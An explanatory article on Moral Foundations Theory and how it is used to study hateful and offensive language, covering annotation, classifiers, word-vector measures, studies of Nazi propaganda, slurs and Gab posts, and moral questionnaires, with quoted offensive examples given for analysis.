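# Moral Foundations Theory and the perception of hateful and offensive language by people and AI systems

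## The six moral foundations and the meanings of offensive language

Moral Foundations Theory is a social psychology theory about what people respond to when they judge something right or wrong. Its current version lists six concerns, called foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, people everywhere can respond to all six, but cultures and individuals weight them very differently. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed it to explain why moral codes across the world resemble each other yet still conflict. Researchers who study insults and hateful posts now use it too, because readers also disagree about what is offensive and because software that filters online comments learns from readers' judgements.

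### Where the theory comes from

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists based morality on one value, or at most two. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology, held that moral development everywhere leads toward a single ideal, justice. Carol Gilligan argued for a separate ethic of care. Both thought morality was about how individuals treat one another.

The challenge came from anthropology. In the 1980s Richard Shweder compared moral ideas in Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in eastern India, with those in Hyde Park, a secular university neighbourhood of Chicago. The study, now online as Shweder (2012), *Culture and moral development*, included children and adults from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar and Judeo-Christian families in Hyde Park. The Brahmans considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his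 father's death, because this broke the rules about death pollution. Such a haircut doesn't hurt or disadvantage any individual, so a psychology of justice and care does little to explain why they thought it was wrong. Shweder later proposed that people speak three moral languages: autonomy (harm, rights, justice), community (duty, respect, loyalty) and divinity (purity, sanctity, sin).

Haidt had worked with Shweder and wanted to connect this variety to evolutionary psychology. In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) took five works, two on what all cultures share, two on how cultures differ and one on morality in other primates, and listed the social situations that people or chimpanzees clearly approve or disapprove of. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five works. Haidt and Joseph added purity because of research on disgust. The founding essay therefore has four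 foundations, although later papers usually credit it with five. Loyalty to an ingroup appears only in a footnote, as the best candidate for a fifth.

Loyalty had become a separate foundation by the time Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) published *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*. Across four studies, they asked people how much each concern mattered to their moral judgements, had them judge statements and scenarios, recorded their reactions to taboo trade-offs, and counted moral words in sermons. Liberals relied mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives drew on all five foundations more evenly.

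In *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013), Graham, Haidt and colleagues later reduced the theory to four claims and wrote that psychologists should abandon it if any one of them fails.

Graham and colleagues use "innate" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. They mean "organized in advance of experience", like a first draft that life then revises. They illustrate this with an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that had never feared snakes. After watching one video of an adult monkey recoiling from a plastic snake, the young monkeys feared it too, but a video of an adult recoiling from plastic flowers did not make them fear flowers. Evolution had prepared the monkeys to learn to fear snakes but not flowers, and Graham and colleagues think children are similarly prepared to learn, say, revenge more easily than love of one's enemies. This is an argument by analogy, since the experiment tested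 fear, not morality.

Cultural learning revises the moral foundations that children are born with. Two girls may start out equally ready to notice rank, but one raised in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders and gods until she does it without thinking, while one raised in a secular American household may reach adulthood without the habit. Cultural learning can also teach cruelty. Haidt and Joseph point out that adults can pass on racism by stirring up disgust at a group's supposed dirtiness or anger at its supposed cheating, and that Hitler did both against Jews. A moral foundation is therefore not good in itself, and the theory describes what moves people without establishing who is right.

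Moral Foundations Theory also claims that moral judgements mostly arise as quick intuitions, and that people reason afterwards, largely to defend those judgements to others. Graham and colleagues don't commit to an exact number of foundations, only to "certainly more than one". Some rivals deny even that. The psychologist Kurt Gray argues that all moral judgement is based on perceived harm.

### The six foundations

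The definitions below follow *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023), which raised the number of foundations from five to six. The example remarks are invented.

| Foundation | What the intuitions are about | A remark likely to offend someone who cares about it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding physical and emotional damage to others | "She should stop whining about the beating. It was funny to watch." |
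| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes for individuals | "People like them shouldn't get the same vote as us." |
| Proportionality | Reward in proportion to merit or contribution | "Hard work is for idiots. Let someone else earn it and take half." |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | "Anyone who died for this country was a fool." |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authorities and defence of tradition | "Why stand up for the judge? He's a clown in a dress." |
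| Purity | Avoiding contamination and degradation of body or spirit | "I'd use your holy book as toilet paper." |

Few real remarks fit only one foundation. The remark about the holy book insults a community as well as a sacred object, and the remark about the vote also involves care because it could hurt the people it describes.

Graham and colleagues also distinguish the original triggers of each foundation from its current ones. They argue that care evolved to make parents respond to their own children's distress, but baby seals and cartoon characters can now trigger the same response. They trace purity to disgust at waste and diseased bodies, which protected people from infection, and list immigration and "deviant sexuality" among its current triggers. This matters for hateful language because it lets people feel the same disgust towards other people as they do towards a source of disease.

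Older publications name each foundation together with its violation: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, and purity (or sanctity)/degradation. Fairness was then a single foundation, but people can mean different things by it. When two colleagues share a bonus, one may call equal halves fair while the other thinks whoever did more work should get more. Critics had complained that the theory ignored concern for equality, and other psychologists had found that beliefs about equal and deserved shares were statistically distinct. Atari and colleagues therefore wrote new questionnaire items and tested them on more than 8,600 people from 25 populations. They found that equality and proportionality were distinct. A person can want both merit rewarded and inequality reduced, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

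The split between equality and proportionality also clarified some political differences, as liberals in these data valued equality more and conservatives valued proportionality more. However, *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes proportionality as a bridge between the two groups, because both value merit and effort. More religious people scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity but also, contrary to what an American reader might expect, higher on equality and lower on proportionality.

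Other sources may give a different list of "the six moral foundations". In 2012 Haidt suggested liberty, with oppression as its violation, as a sixth foundation, while keeping fairness as a single foundation. The early evidence came from *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012), whose large web sample included 11,994 self-described libertarians. They endorsed individual liberty more strongly than liberals and conservatives did, and every other moral principle less strongly. The 2023 list does not include liberty, so studies that use the newer questionnaire do not measure it.

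### Binding foundations

Researchers often group loyalty, authority and purity together as the binding foundations. Smith (2014) explains that these share a view of morality that keeps self-expression in check for the good of family, clan or country. Care and fairness, which researchers call the individualizing foundations, instead protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. A joke about the flag injures nobody in particular, so a person who thinks only about individual victims may not see why it is offensive, while someone who cares about the binding foundations may see why at once.

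The grouping rests heavily on North American and English-speaking samples. In earlier work with the older questionnaire, Atari, Graham and Dehghani found that the foundations formed two separate clusters in the United States, one of care and fairness and one of the three binding foundations, but were much more densely connected in Iran. Atari and colleagues conclude that this clear division is probably a feature of WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) rather than of morality in general. Proportionality fits the scheme poorly even in the West, since conservatives score higher on it, just as they do on the binding foundations. "Binding" is a useful shorthand for American data, but it is riskier to use in a study that spans continents.

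### Offensive, toxic, hateful

People use these three words almost interchangeably, but studies should not. The choice of word changes the question given to annotators, the people who read texts and label or rate them.

*Offensive language* is language a reader finds insulting or hurtful, whoever its target is. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked participants in 21 countries to rate social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half received a definition of "extremely offensive" as profanity, or "strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language" that uses "fighting or hurtful words" to insult a particular person or group. The other half relied on their own sense of the word. Davani and colleagues regard the rating as a moral judgement in either case, since participants decide where acceptable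 speech ends.

Annotators rated comments for *toxicity* in the datasets of Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Annotators are therefore in effect predicting how others will react, and they can expect a comment to make others leave even if it doesn't bother them.

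*Hate speech* is language that attacks or degrades people because of a group they belong to. Definitions differ between studies and between countries' laws, and some datasets cover only one kind of target. EDOS, a collection of 20,000 English social media comments, deals with sexism, and its categories range from threats and incitement to much milder material. Two of the milder categories don't require rude words. "Animosity" is "language which expresses implicit or subtle sexism, stereotypes or descriptive statements", and "prejudiced discussion" is language that denies discrimination exists and justifies sexist treatment.

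The labels therefore overlap only partly. "Shut up, you idiot" is offensive and toxic but does not attack anyone for belonging to a group. A courteous paragraph arguing that an ethnic group is unfit to govern itself is hate speech under most research definitions, even though it contains no profanity. A result about one of these properties may not hold for the others.

### The homemaker sentence

*Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2024), a study of the arguments that AI systems produce about sexist posts, includes an example that illustrates how the theory applies to such posts. One sentence in the example describes being a homemaker and mother as a woman's "most sacred duty", and a second expresses regret that modern careers lead women away from this "noble role".

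One reader objects that the statement narrows women's choices and gives them a lesser place in society. In the theory's terms, the statement violates care and equality. Another reader sees it as expressing a deeply held value. "Sacred" is a word associated with purity, and defending the traditional family expresses loyalty. This second reader may not see how anyone could take offence, and may well be offended by the accusation of sexism.

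The wording of the question also matters here. The sentence contains no swearing or fighting words, so it hardly meets the definition of extremely offensive language that Davani and colleagues gave to half of their participants. Whether it would drive anyone out of a discussion depends on who is taking part. But it easily fits the EDOS wording on stereotypes.

Guo and colleagues use the sentence as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how actual readers divide. Atari and colleagues put the defence of tradition under authority, so an analyst could replace loyalty with authority and have just as good a case. A devout woman with a career might also score high on purity and still find the sentence insulting. The theory offers a possible reason for the disagreement, but researchers have to measure whether readers' moral concerns predict their reactions.

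They measure it in three different places, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- **The reader.** A questionnaire yields a person's scores on the foundations, and researchers check whether, for example, people who score high on equality rate the homemaker sentence as more offensive.
- **The text.** An annotator or a program marks the sentence as speaking of purity or loyalty, regardless of how anyone feels about it.
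- **The output of a model.** Researchers ask an AI system why the sentence is or is not sexist and count the foundations it names.

Purity words in a post do not establish the values of the people who dislike it. Likewise, an AI system that appeals to care in its answer shows only that it can make that argument. Guo and colleagues attribute such answers to patterns in the training data rather than to values the system holds.

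### From labels to software

Most datasets collect several annotators' judgements of each text but keep only one label, often the *majority label*. If two of three annotators call the homemaker sentence sexist, it enters the dataset as sexist and the third opinion is lost. Many opinions are lost this way. Three annotators had read each of the 2,140 EDOS posts in the two categories of implicit sexism. Guo and colleagues found that the annotators disagreed about nearly half of these posts, and about 72.5 percent of the small group of 91 backhanded compliments.

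A *classifier* is a program that learns from such labelled texts to label new ones. It picks up statistical connections between wording and label, and a platform can then run it on millions of comments that no human has read. A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write text. It can also label posts without special training if someone asks it, for example, whether a post is sexist.

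To see how well either kind of system does, researchers often report an *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that 20 comments out of 100 carry the label "hateful", and a classifier flags 25 comments, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 15/25 or 0.60. Its recall, the share of hateful comments it finds, is 15/20 or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

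F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Accuracy would be misleading here, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 80 times out of 100 but have an F1 score of 0.

Guo and colleagues tested eight language models, most of them from 2023, on the implicitly sexist posts mixed with 1,000 harmless ones. The scores, averaged over the two classes, ranged from 0.53, close to guessing, to 0.88 for Mistral. Those models are old by now, but this kind of score still measures agreement with the labels in the dataset. If the annotators split two to one on a post, a model gets full credit for matching the majority label and none for matching the third annotator's.

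## The moral language found in hateful texts

A reader can see at once that "most sacred duty" is purity language. But to find out how often hateful texts draw on each foundation, researchers have to analyze thousands or even millions of sentences, so they need to measure moral content automatically. They can count words from a list, compare texts with the list using word vectors, or train a classifier. Most studies below use the older set of five foundations, and many treat a foundation's virtue (such as care) and its vice (harm) as separate labels.

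### Word lists

The best-known set of word lists is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which Graham, Haidt and Nosek used in their study of sermons. It has a virtue list and a vice list for each of the five foundations, and a program counts how many words of a text are on each list. The method takes little computation, and anyone can check why a text got its score.

Counting moral words also misses a lot. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a collection of tweets in four languages, gives the example of a fan who will stand by a team whether it wins or loses 10–0. The fan is clearly expressing loyalty, but never uses a word like "loyal". The paper also cites a 2021 study that compared people's Facebook updates with their answers to a moral questionnaire. People who scored higher on care, fairness or purity used more words from the matching list, but the study found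 no such relationship for loyalty and authority. A count of loyalty words is therefore weak evidence of how much the writer values loyalty.

### Word vectors

*Dictionaries and distributions* (2018) introduced a method that can find moral content even when a text contains none of the listed words. It relies on word vectors, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred per word. A program derives them from huge amounts of text in such a way that words with similar contexts get similar numbers. To score a sentence for purity, the program averages the vectors of the purity words, averages the vectors of the words in the sentence, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

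cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles, which counts as no similarity.

Here is an invented example with only two numbers per word. Suppose the purity list consists of "filth" (4, 1) and "disgust" (2, 1), so that its average is (3, 1). The text "vermin everywhere" consists of "vermin" (3, 2) and "everywhere" (1, 2), with an average of (2, 2). The cosine is

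(3 × 2 + 1 × 2) / (√10 × √8) = 8 / 8.94 ≈ 0.89

A text about late trains with an average of (0, 2) would score 2 / (√10 × 2) ≈ 0.32 on purity. The first text scores much higher, although neither of its words is on the list.

Averaging word vectors ignores word order, so "they are vermin" and "they are not vermin" get nearly the same score. Opposites such as "clean" and "dirty" also tend to have similar vectors, because people use them in similar sentences. The score therefore measures how close a text is to the subject of purity, but it is a poor guide to what the writer thinks about purity.

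### Hand labels and classifiers

The third method requires people to read the texts first. In *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues published 35,108 tweets, each labelled for the five virtues and five vices or as having no moral content. The tweets came from seven sources, including the Black Lives Matter and #MeToo movements, Hurricane Sandy, and an existing collection of tweets containing words from a hate speech lexicon. Thirteen trained undergraduates labelled the tweets, with at least three reading each one. Ten placed themselves on the liberal side of the political scale and two on the conservative side.

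Hoover and colleagues then tested how well several methods could reproduce the majority labels. In each case they trained a classifier, giving it counts from the word lists, word-vector scores or the tweets themselves. These are the F1 scores over the whole corpus:

| What the classifier used | Any moral content | Care | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Dictionary | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
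| An updated version of the dictionary | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Word-vector scores | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| The full tweet, with a neural network | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The neural network did best throughout, although it is an older design than today's language models. Purity was hard for every method, and word vectors did worse on it than plain word counts. This is a problem for research on hateful language, which often uses word vectors and often concerns purity. On the tweets from the hate speech collection, no method scored above 0.14 even at telling moral from non-moral tweets.

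Part of the trouble is that moral content was rare in that collection and people disagreed about it. Kappa measures agreement between annotators beyond what chance would produce, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For degradation, the vice label for purity, kappa in the hate speech collection was 0.07, while a version adjusted for rare labels was 0.80. Both figures can be right because annotators who hardly ever use a label agree on nearly every tweet by leaving it off, even if they rarely agree on which tweets deserve it. Hoover and colleagues also chose not to push for more agreement, because they regard moral judgements of text as partly subjective and didn't want training to remove real differences between annotators.

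### Nazi propaganda

*The (moral) language of hate* (Kennedy, Golazizian and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of morality in hateful texts. It tested whether hateful language is also moral language in three very different kinds of text, starting with propaganda from Nazi Germany.

They collected nearly 50,000 sentences from *Mein Kampf* and English translations of 264 speeches and articles from 1933 to 1945. Using lists of words such as "German" and "Jewry", they picked out 5,939 sentences about Germans and 3,331 about Jews, excluding any that mentioned both. They gave every sentence a word-vector score for each of the five foundations, with virtue and vice words merged. As a check, trained coders labelled 1,000 passages by hand, and their labels correlated with the scores for every foundation.

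Of the three foundations that Kennedy and colleagues had predicted would be associated with sentences about Jews (purity, loyalty and authority), only purity was. Sentences about Germans scored higher on loyalty and authority, and also on fairness, which they had not predicted. The Nazis often wrote about injustices that Germany had supposedly suffered, which may explain the fairness result.

The differences are small. Sentences about Jews scored 0.113 standard deviations higher on purity than sentences about Germans. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random sentence about Jews would score higher on purity than a random sentence about Germans about 53 times out of 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. The gap in care was about twice as large, with sentences about Jews scoring 0.231 standard deviations lower. Kennedy and colleagues later call purity "by far the strongest predictor"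 of hateful rhetoric in the propaganda, but this goes well beyond their results, since the drop in care language was larger.

The highest-scoring sentences also show how rough the method is. Among the sentences about Jews, one of the top three for care is "The Jews have never done us any harm…", and one of the top three for fairness calls for "legal guarantees against any form of discrimination". The propagandists presumably brought up these views to attack them. The purity examples fit the interpretation better. One accuses Jews of a "parasitic principle of concealment".

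Nazi texts also scored higher on all five foundations than Wikipedia sentences on related subjects, and generally scored lower than the King James Bible. Political speeches unsurprisingly contain more moral language than an encyclopaedia. A comparison with speeches by the Nazis' opponents would have been more informative, because both sides would have been trying to persuade.

### Slurs in 25 languages

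For their second study, Kennedy and colleagues used Weaponized Word, a database of hateful terms. They kept discriminatory terms, such as ethnic slurs, and dropped languages with fewer than ten usable terms, which left 25 languages. Professional translators translated twenty moral vice words, four for each foundation, into the other 24 languages. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between each discriminatory term and each vice word, using word vectors trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages.

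The paper is inconsistent about which moral foundation is closest to the slurs. One sentence in the results section says purity is significantly closer than all the others. The abstract and discussion name loyalty instead, and the text accompanying the chart of individual languages says slurs load onto loyalty overall. A separate analysis by target also favours loyalty, which scored higher than purity for slurs about ethnicity, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. Loyalty is therefore better supported, and "purity" looks like an error.

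A single wrong word would not explain every discrepancy, however. In the same results passage, care ranks below every other foundation, but in the analysis by target it ranks above purity for slurs about ethnicity and nationality. The two analyses treat the languages differently, so they needn't agree exactly, but anyone who cites this study for a ranking of foundations should be cautious.

Individual languages also varied a lot around the average. Slurs were close to loyalty words in Arabic, English, German, Persian and Russian, but not in Hindi, Japanese or Korean. Fairness scored high in Finnish, Hindi and Korean, and authority in Japanese and Swedish. Some of this variation may be noise, because the lists for some languages were short and Kennedy and colleagues did not have native speakers analyse each language.

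The meaning of the similarity is also debatable. The study's loyalty words are about betrayal, and a word like "traitor" is itself an insult. It would appear near slurs in angry texts even if the people who use slurs had no particular interest in loyalty. Kennedy and colleagues did compare slurs with 48 general categories of words, and found that slurs were closer to loyalty than to all but five of them. The five exceptions included anger, which fits this explanation, but also home and biological processes, which are harder to explain.

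### Degrading language on Gab

The third and largest study used 27,655 posts from Gab, a social media site with few rules about hate speech and many far-right users. At least three annotators had read each post and marked it for two kinds of hateful rhetoric: calls for violence and "human degradation", which means attacks on the dignity of a group. Annotators also labelled the same posts for the moral foundations.

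Kennedy and colleagues used these labels to train classifiers based on BERT, an early language model, and ran them on a much larger collection. The main analysis covers 4,234,535 posts by 59,544 users according to the methods section, though the introduction gives 5,937,000 posts. They left out users with fewer than ten posts or more than 500, partly to exclude bots. They then estimated how the chance that a post contains hateful rhetoric depends on its five moral vice labels.

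They did this with logistic regression, which works with odds rather than probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The regression adds up coefficients to get the logarithm of the odds. For degrading language, the intercept is −3.359 and the coefficient for the purity vice label is 2.649. For a post without any vice label, by a user with average habits:

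- log-odds = −3.359
- odds = e^(−3.359) ≈ 0.035
- probability = 0.035 / 1.035 ≈ 3.4%

If the post has the purity vice label and no other:

- log-odds = −3.359 + 2.649 = −0.710
- odds = e^(−0.710) ≈ 0.492
- probability = 0.492 / 1.492 ≈ 33%

The odds that a post is degrading are about 14 times as high if it contains purity language, because the odds ratio is e^2.649 ≈ 14.1. The probability is only about ten times as high, rising from 3.4% to about 33%, whereas multiplying 3.4% by 14 would give 47%. The difference grows as degrading posts become more common. If half of all posts were degrading, an odds ratio of 14 would raise the probability from 50% to 93%, which is less than double. Kennedy and colleagues describe posts with purity language as 14 times more likely to be degrading, which makes the common mistake of treating an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities.

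The care vice label (harm) matters most for calls for violence. With an intercept of −7.026 and a coefficient of 3.982, the label raises the probability of a call for violence from about 0.09% to 4.5%. The odds ratio of 53 is close to the ratio of the probabilities, about 51, because calls for violence are so rare. Even with the increase, more than 95% of posts with only the harm label contain no call for violence.

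The table gives the results for all five labels. Each probability is for a post with only that label and is calculated from the published coefficients.

| Moral vice label | Degrading language: odds ratio | Probability | Call for violence: odds ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.4% | – | 0.09% |
| Care (harm) | 3.3 | 10% | 53 | 4.5% |
| Fairness (cheating) | 2.4 | 8% | 0.5 | 0.05% |
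| Loyalty (betrayal) | 3.7 | 12% | 4.1 | 0.36% |
| Authority (subversion) | 1.2 | 4% | 0.6 | 0.05% |
| Purity (degradation) | 14 | 33% | 1.4 | 0.12% |

Purity stands out for its association with degrading language, but it is barely associated with calls for violence. Accusations of cheating and subversion are associated with fewer calls for violence. Different kinds of hateful rhetoric are therefore associated with different moral foundations. According to the models, differences between users account for over a third of the variation in degrading language that the labels don't explain, and a little under 30% of the unexplained variation in calls for violence.

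### How far the labels overlap

The labels behind these results may measure the same thing twice. "Degradation" covers language about contamination and defilement, while "human degradation" covers language that attacks a group's dignity. A post that calls immigrants a disease meets both definitions, so an annotator who follows the instructions has to apply both labels. A strong association between the two therefore partly reflects the labelling instructions. The same is true of harm and calls for violence, as Kennedy and colleagues largely concede when they note that calls for violence often imply an endorsement of harm.

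The overlap can't be complete. If it were, degrading language would be almost certain whenever the purity vice label is present, but its estimated probability in the model is 33%. Nobody knows how large the odds ratio of 14 would have been if the labels had been designed to keep the two apart. One could label purity language only in sentences that don't mention the target group, then check whether it still goes with degrading language elsewhere in the post.

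Kennedy and colleagues also checked whether classifier errors might have created the pattern, since classifiers had labeled the millions of posts. A single slur, for instance, could have triggered both labels. They repeated the analysis on the 27,655 posts with human labels. The odds ratio for purity and degrading language was 14.6, almost the same as before. For harm and calls for violence it was 70.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 47 to 107. Classifier errors clearly did not create the association, but the check cannot remove the overlap in definitions, which also affects the human labels.

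Agreement between the annotators is also hard to judge because, for the moral vice labels, Kennedy and colleagues report only adjusted kappa, which ranges from 0.75 to 0.83. In the Twitter corpus, degradation had a similar adjusted kappa but an ordinary kappa of 0.07. Vice labels may well have been more common on Gab, which would make the figures there more meaningful, but the adjusted figures don't show whether they were.

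All three studies are observational, as Kennedy and colleagues stress. They show which kinds of language occur together, and the Gab results come from a single English-language site whose users have their own favourite targets.

### Four languages

Trager and colleagues' collection contains 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, each with moral labels. Of these, 1,453 are hateful. In all four languages, they found that harm and degradation were the labels that most often accompanied hate speech. Hateful tweets had vice labels far more often than virtue labels, though some writers appealed to virtues such as loyalty to justify hostility to outsiders. Degradation and betrayal were more prominent in English and Italian hate speech, while Portuguese and Persian hate speech also emphasized violations of fairness and loyalty.

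Trager and colleagues add that annotators rarely labelled a hateful tweet as non-moral, and conclude that hate speech almost always has a moral framing. But annotators evidently found moral content in nearly all the Persian and English tweets, hateful or not, so finding it in the hateful ones is weak evidence of anything specific to hate speech. The non-moral category contains none of the words in the Persian tweets and under 2% of the words in the English tweets, although about half of the Persian tweets and more than half of the English ones were not hateful.

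In the Twitter corpus, by contrast, a majority of annotators found no moral content in 4,452 (about 90%) of the 4,961 tweets that Hoover and colleagues labelled from the hate speech collection. Only 106 tweets received the degradation label and 195 the harm label. Moral content was this rare even though the sampling method favoured tweets with high word-vector scores for it.

The two results may be compatible. The older collection consists of tweets that contain words from a hate speech lexicon, and people also use such words as casual insults or among friends. Trager and colleagues used tweets that a person had judged to be hate speech or not. Moral language may be usual in deliberate attacks on groups but not in crude language generally. However, the two studies also had different trained annotators and tweets from different places, and either difference could account for much of the gap.

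The comparison between languages has a similar weakness. The Portuguese tweets had two annotators, while the other languages had one each. When Italian hate speech appears to involve more degradation than Persian hate speech, the reason might be the culture, the annotator or the choice of tweets. For example, most of the Portuguese tweets come from the day in April 2020 when Brazil's justice minister resigned from Jair Bolsonaro's government, so mentions of betrayal are unsurprising.

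### Moral posts and hateful replies

In *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2022) examined whether moral language in one person's post is associated with hate speech in other people's replies, rather than in the same text. They collected 691,234 tweets from 2021 by members of the US Congress, people who work for television news networks, and activists for the climate, animal rights and LGBTQIA+ causes, along with about 35.5 million replies. They counted the moral words in each original tweet and used a classifier to find hateful replies.

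Each additional moral word in a post was associated with higher odds that a reply was hateful, by 10.8% for politicians, 14.7% for news people and 16.5% for activists. For words that are both moral and emotional, the increase was between 9.4% and 20.6%. Purely emotional words made almost no difference, so emotional language alone doesn't explain the pattern.

One extra moral word has a modest effect in absolute terms. On average, 3.26% of the replies to a politician's tweet were hateful. Raising the odds by 10.8% would bring this to about 3.6%, or one more hateful reply in every 300. Three extra moral words would bring it to about 4.4%, or about 11 more hateful replies for every 1,000 a politician receives.

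Solovev and Pröllochs controlled for differences between authors and for the length and complexity of each tweet. As a sanity check, they tested whether the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet predicted hateful replies, and it had practically no effect. The main analysis doesn't control for the subject of the tweet, which is a more plausible alternative explanation. A tweet about abortion or police violence is likely to contain more moral words than one about a new bridge, and it would probably attract more hate however the author phrased it.

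The measure of hate speech is also not very precise. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on hateful and harmless replies, was 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. Random mistakes would usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. But if the classifier tends to mislabel moral criticism as hate, and moral posts attract moral criticism, its mistakes would make the relationship look stronger.

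Solovev and Pröllochs counted moral words without separating them by foundation, so their study can't show whether, for example, purity language attracts more hate than fairness language. They also say they are not advising people to avoid moral language.

### From moral blame to justified hatred

Kennedy and colleagues offer two explanations for the moral language in hateful texts. People who hate a group may sincerely believe that it is morally corrupt, or they may use moral language because it persuades others and makes violence look legitimate. The texts fit both explanations, but an experiment can at least test one step in the reasoning, namely whether people find hateful acts more acceptable when they believe that the victims have done something wrong.

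Hoover, Atari and colleagues (2021) ran such experiments among the five American studies in *Investigating the role of group-based morality in extreme behavioral expressions of prejudice*. They expected the binding foundations to matter most, because people who care about them should be quicker to see outsiders as a moral threat to the group.

The first study compared 3,108 US counties. Counties where residents put more weight on the binding foundations had more hate groups, with an odds ratio of 1.32 for each standard deviation. This association held after adjustment for education, poverty, ethnic composition and voting. But when the analysis compared only counties within the same state, the association shrank by about 40% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Hoover and colleagues note that this comparison has little statistical power, because counties in one state tend to be alike.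 Still, some unmeasured difference between states could explain the result.

The next two studies asked people how justified four acts would be: posting hate speech on Facebook, distributing it on flyers, and attacking a member of the group verbally or physically. The targets were Muslims "spreading Islamic values" in one study and Mexican immigrants taking jobs in the other. In the study about Mexican immigrants, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the binding foundations had about five times the odds of giving a higher justification rating. People who put more weight on care and fairness found the acts less justified. The belief that the group had done something morally wrong accounted for part of the association with the binding foundations, and adjusting for political ideology made little difference.

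To test whether seeing a group as immoral leads people to justify hateful acts against it, Hoover and colleagues invented an immigrant group, the "Sandirians", so that participants would have no prior opinion of it. They randomly assigned participants to read a description that made the group's behaviour seem either more or less immoral. Those who read the more immoral version had 4.2 times the odds of finding hateful acts more justified. The 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 16.5, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

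That experiment still mixed moral blame with economic threat, because the Sandirians were taking jobs. In the last study, another fictional group therefore did something offensive that threatened nobody's job or safety but violated either the binding foundations or care and fairness. Hoover and colleagues estimated how much the description, by making the group seem morally wrong, raised the probability that people would call a hateful act at least slightly justified. When the violation concerned the binding foundations, the estimate was 53 percentage points (with an interval from 13 to 87) for people who cared a lot about those foundations and 1 point for people who cared little. When it concerned care and fairness, the estimate was 8 or 9 points, whether or not people cared a lot about them.

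## Measuring a reader's moral profile

To say that someone cares a lot about the binding foundations, as Hoover and colleagues did, researchers have to measure that concern. They nearly always use a questionnaire, and the person's scores on all the foundations make up a moral profile. The two common versions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire are the MFQ-30, which covers the five older foundations, and the newer MFQ-2, which covers six. Some researchers now give these questionnaires to language models too.

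### The MFQ-30

The MFQ-30 is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008). It has six scored questions per foundation, split between two formats. In the first half, people rate how relevant considerations such as "Whether or not someone did something disgusting" are to their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). In the second half, they rate their agreement with moral statements, also from 0 to 5. Two extra questions identify careless participants. For example, someone who rates being good at math as extremely relevant to right and wrong is probably not reading the questions.

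A reader's score for each foundation is the sum of their ratings. Suppose a reader named Maya rates the three purity considerations 2, 3 and 0, and the three purity statements 2, 1 and 1. Her purity score is 9 out of 30, somewhat below the average of 12.6 listed on the scoring sheet for politically moderate Americans.

Maya answered 0 to the question about whether someone acted in a way God would approve of. As an atheist, she could hardly have answered otherwise, even if she cared a great deal about decency. Atari and colleagues accept the criticism that this question partly measured religious identity, and they left it out of the MFQ-2.

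### The MFQ-2

The MFQ-2 has 36 statements, six per foundation. People say how well each one describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), and the score for a foundation is the average of its six answers. The MFQ-2 leaves out the old questionnaire's relevance ratings because they had made the scores less consistent and some researchers had used only that half of the questionnaire. Davani and colleagues used the MFQ-2 in their 21-country study of offensiveness.

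These are Maya's answers to the six purity statements, in shortened form:

| Purity statement | Maya's answer |
|---|---|
| The body is like a temple | 3 |
| Chastity is an important virtue | 2 |
| Casual use of foul language upsets me | 5 |
| An acquaintance's harmless sexual fetish would make me uneasy | 1 |
| Natural medicines are better than identical artificial ones | 3 |
| I admire people who stay virgins until marriage | 1 |

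The answers add up to 15, so her purity score is 15/6 = 2.5. The same calculation for the other foundations might give her 4.5 for care, 3.7 for equality, 3.2 for proportionality, 2.3 for loyalty and 2.5 for authority.

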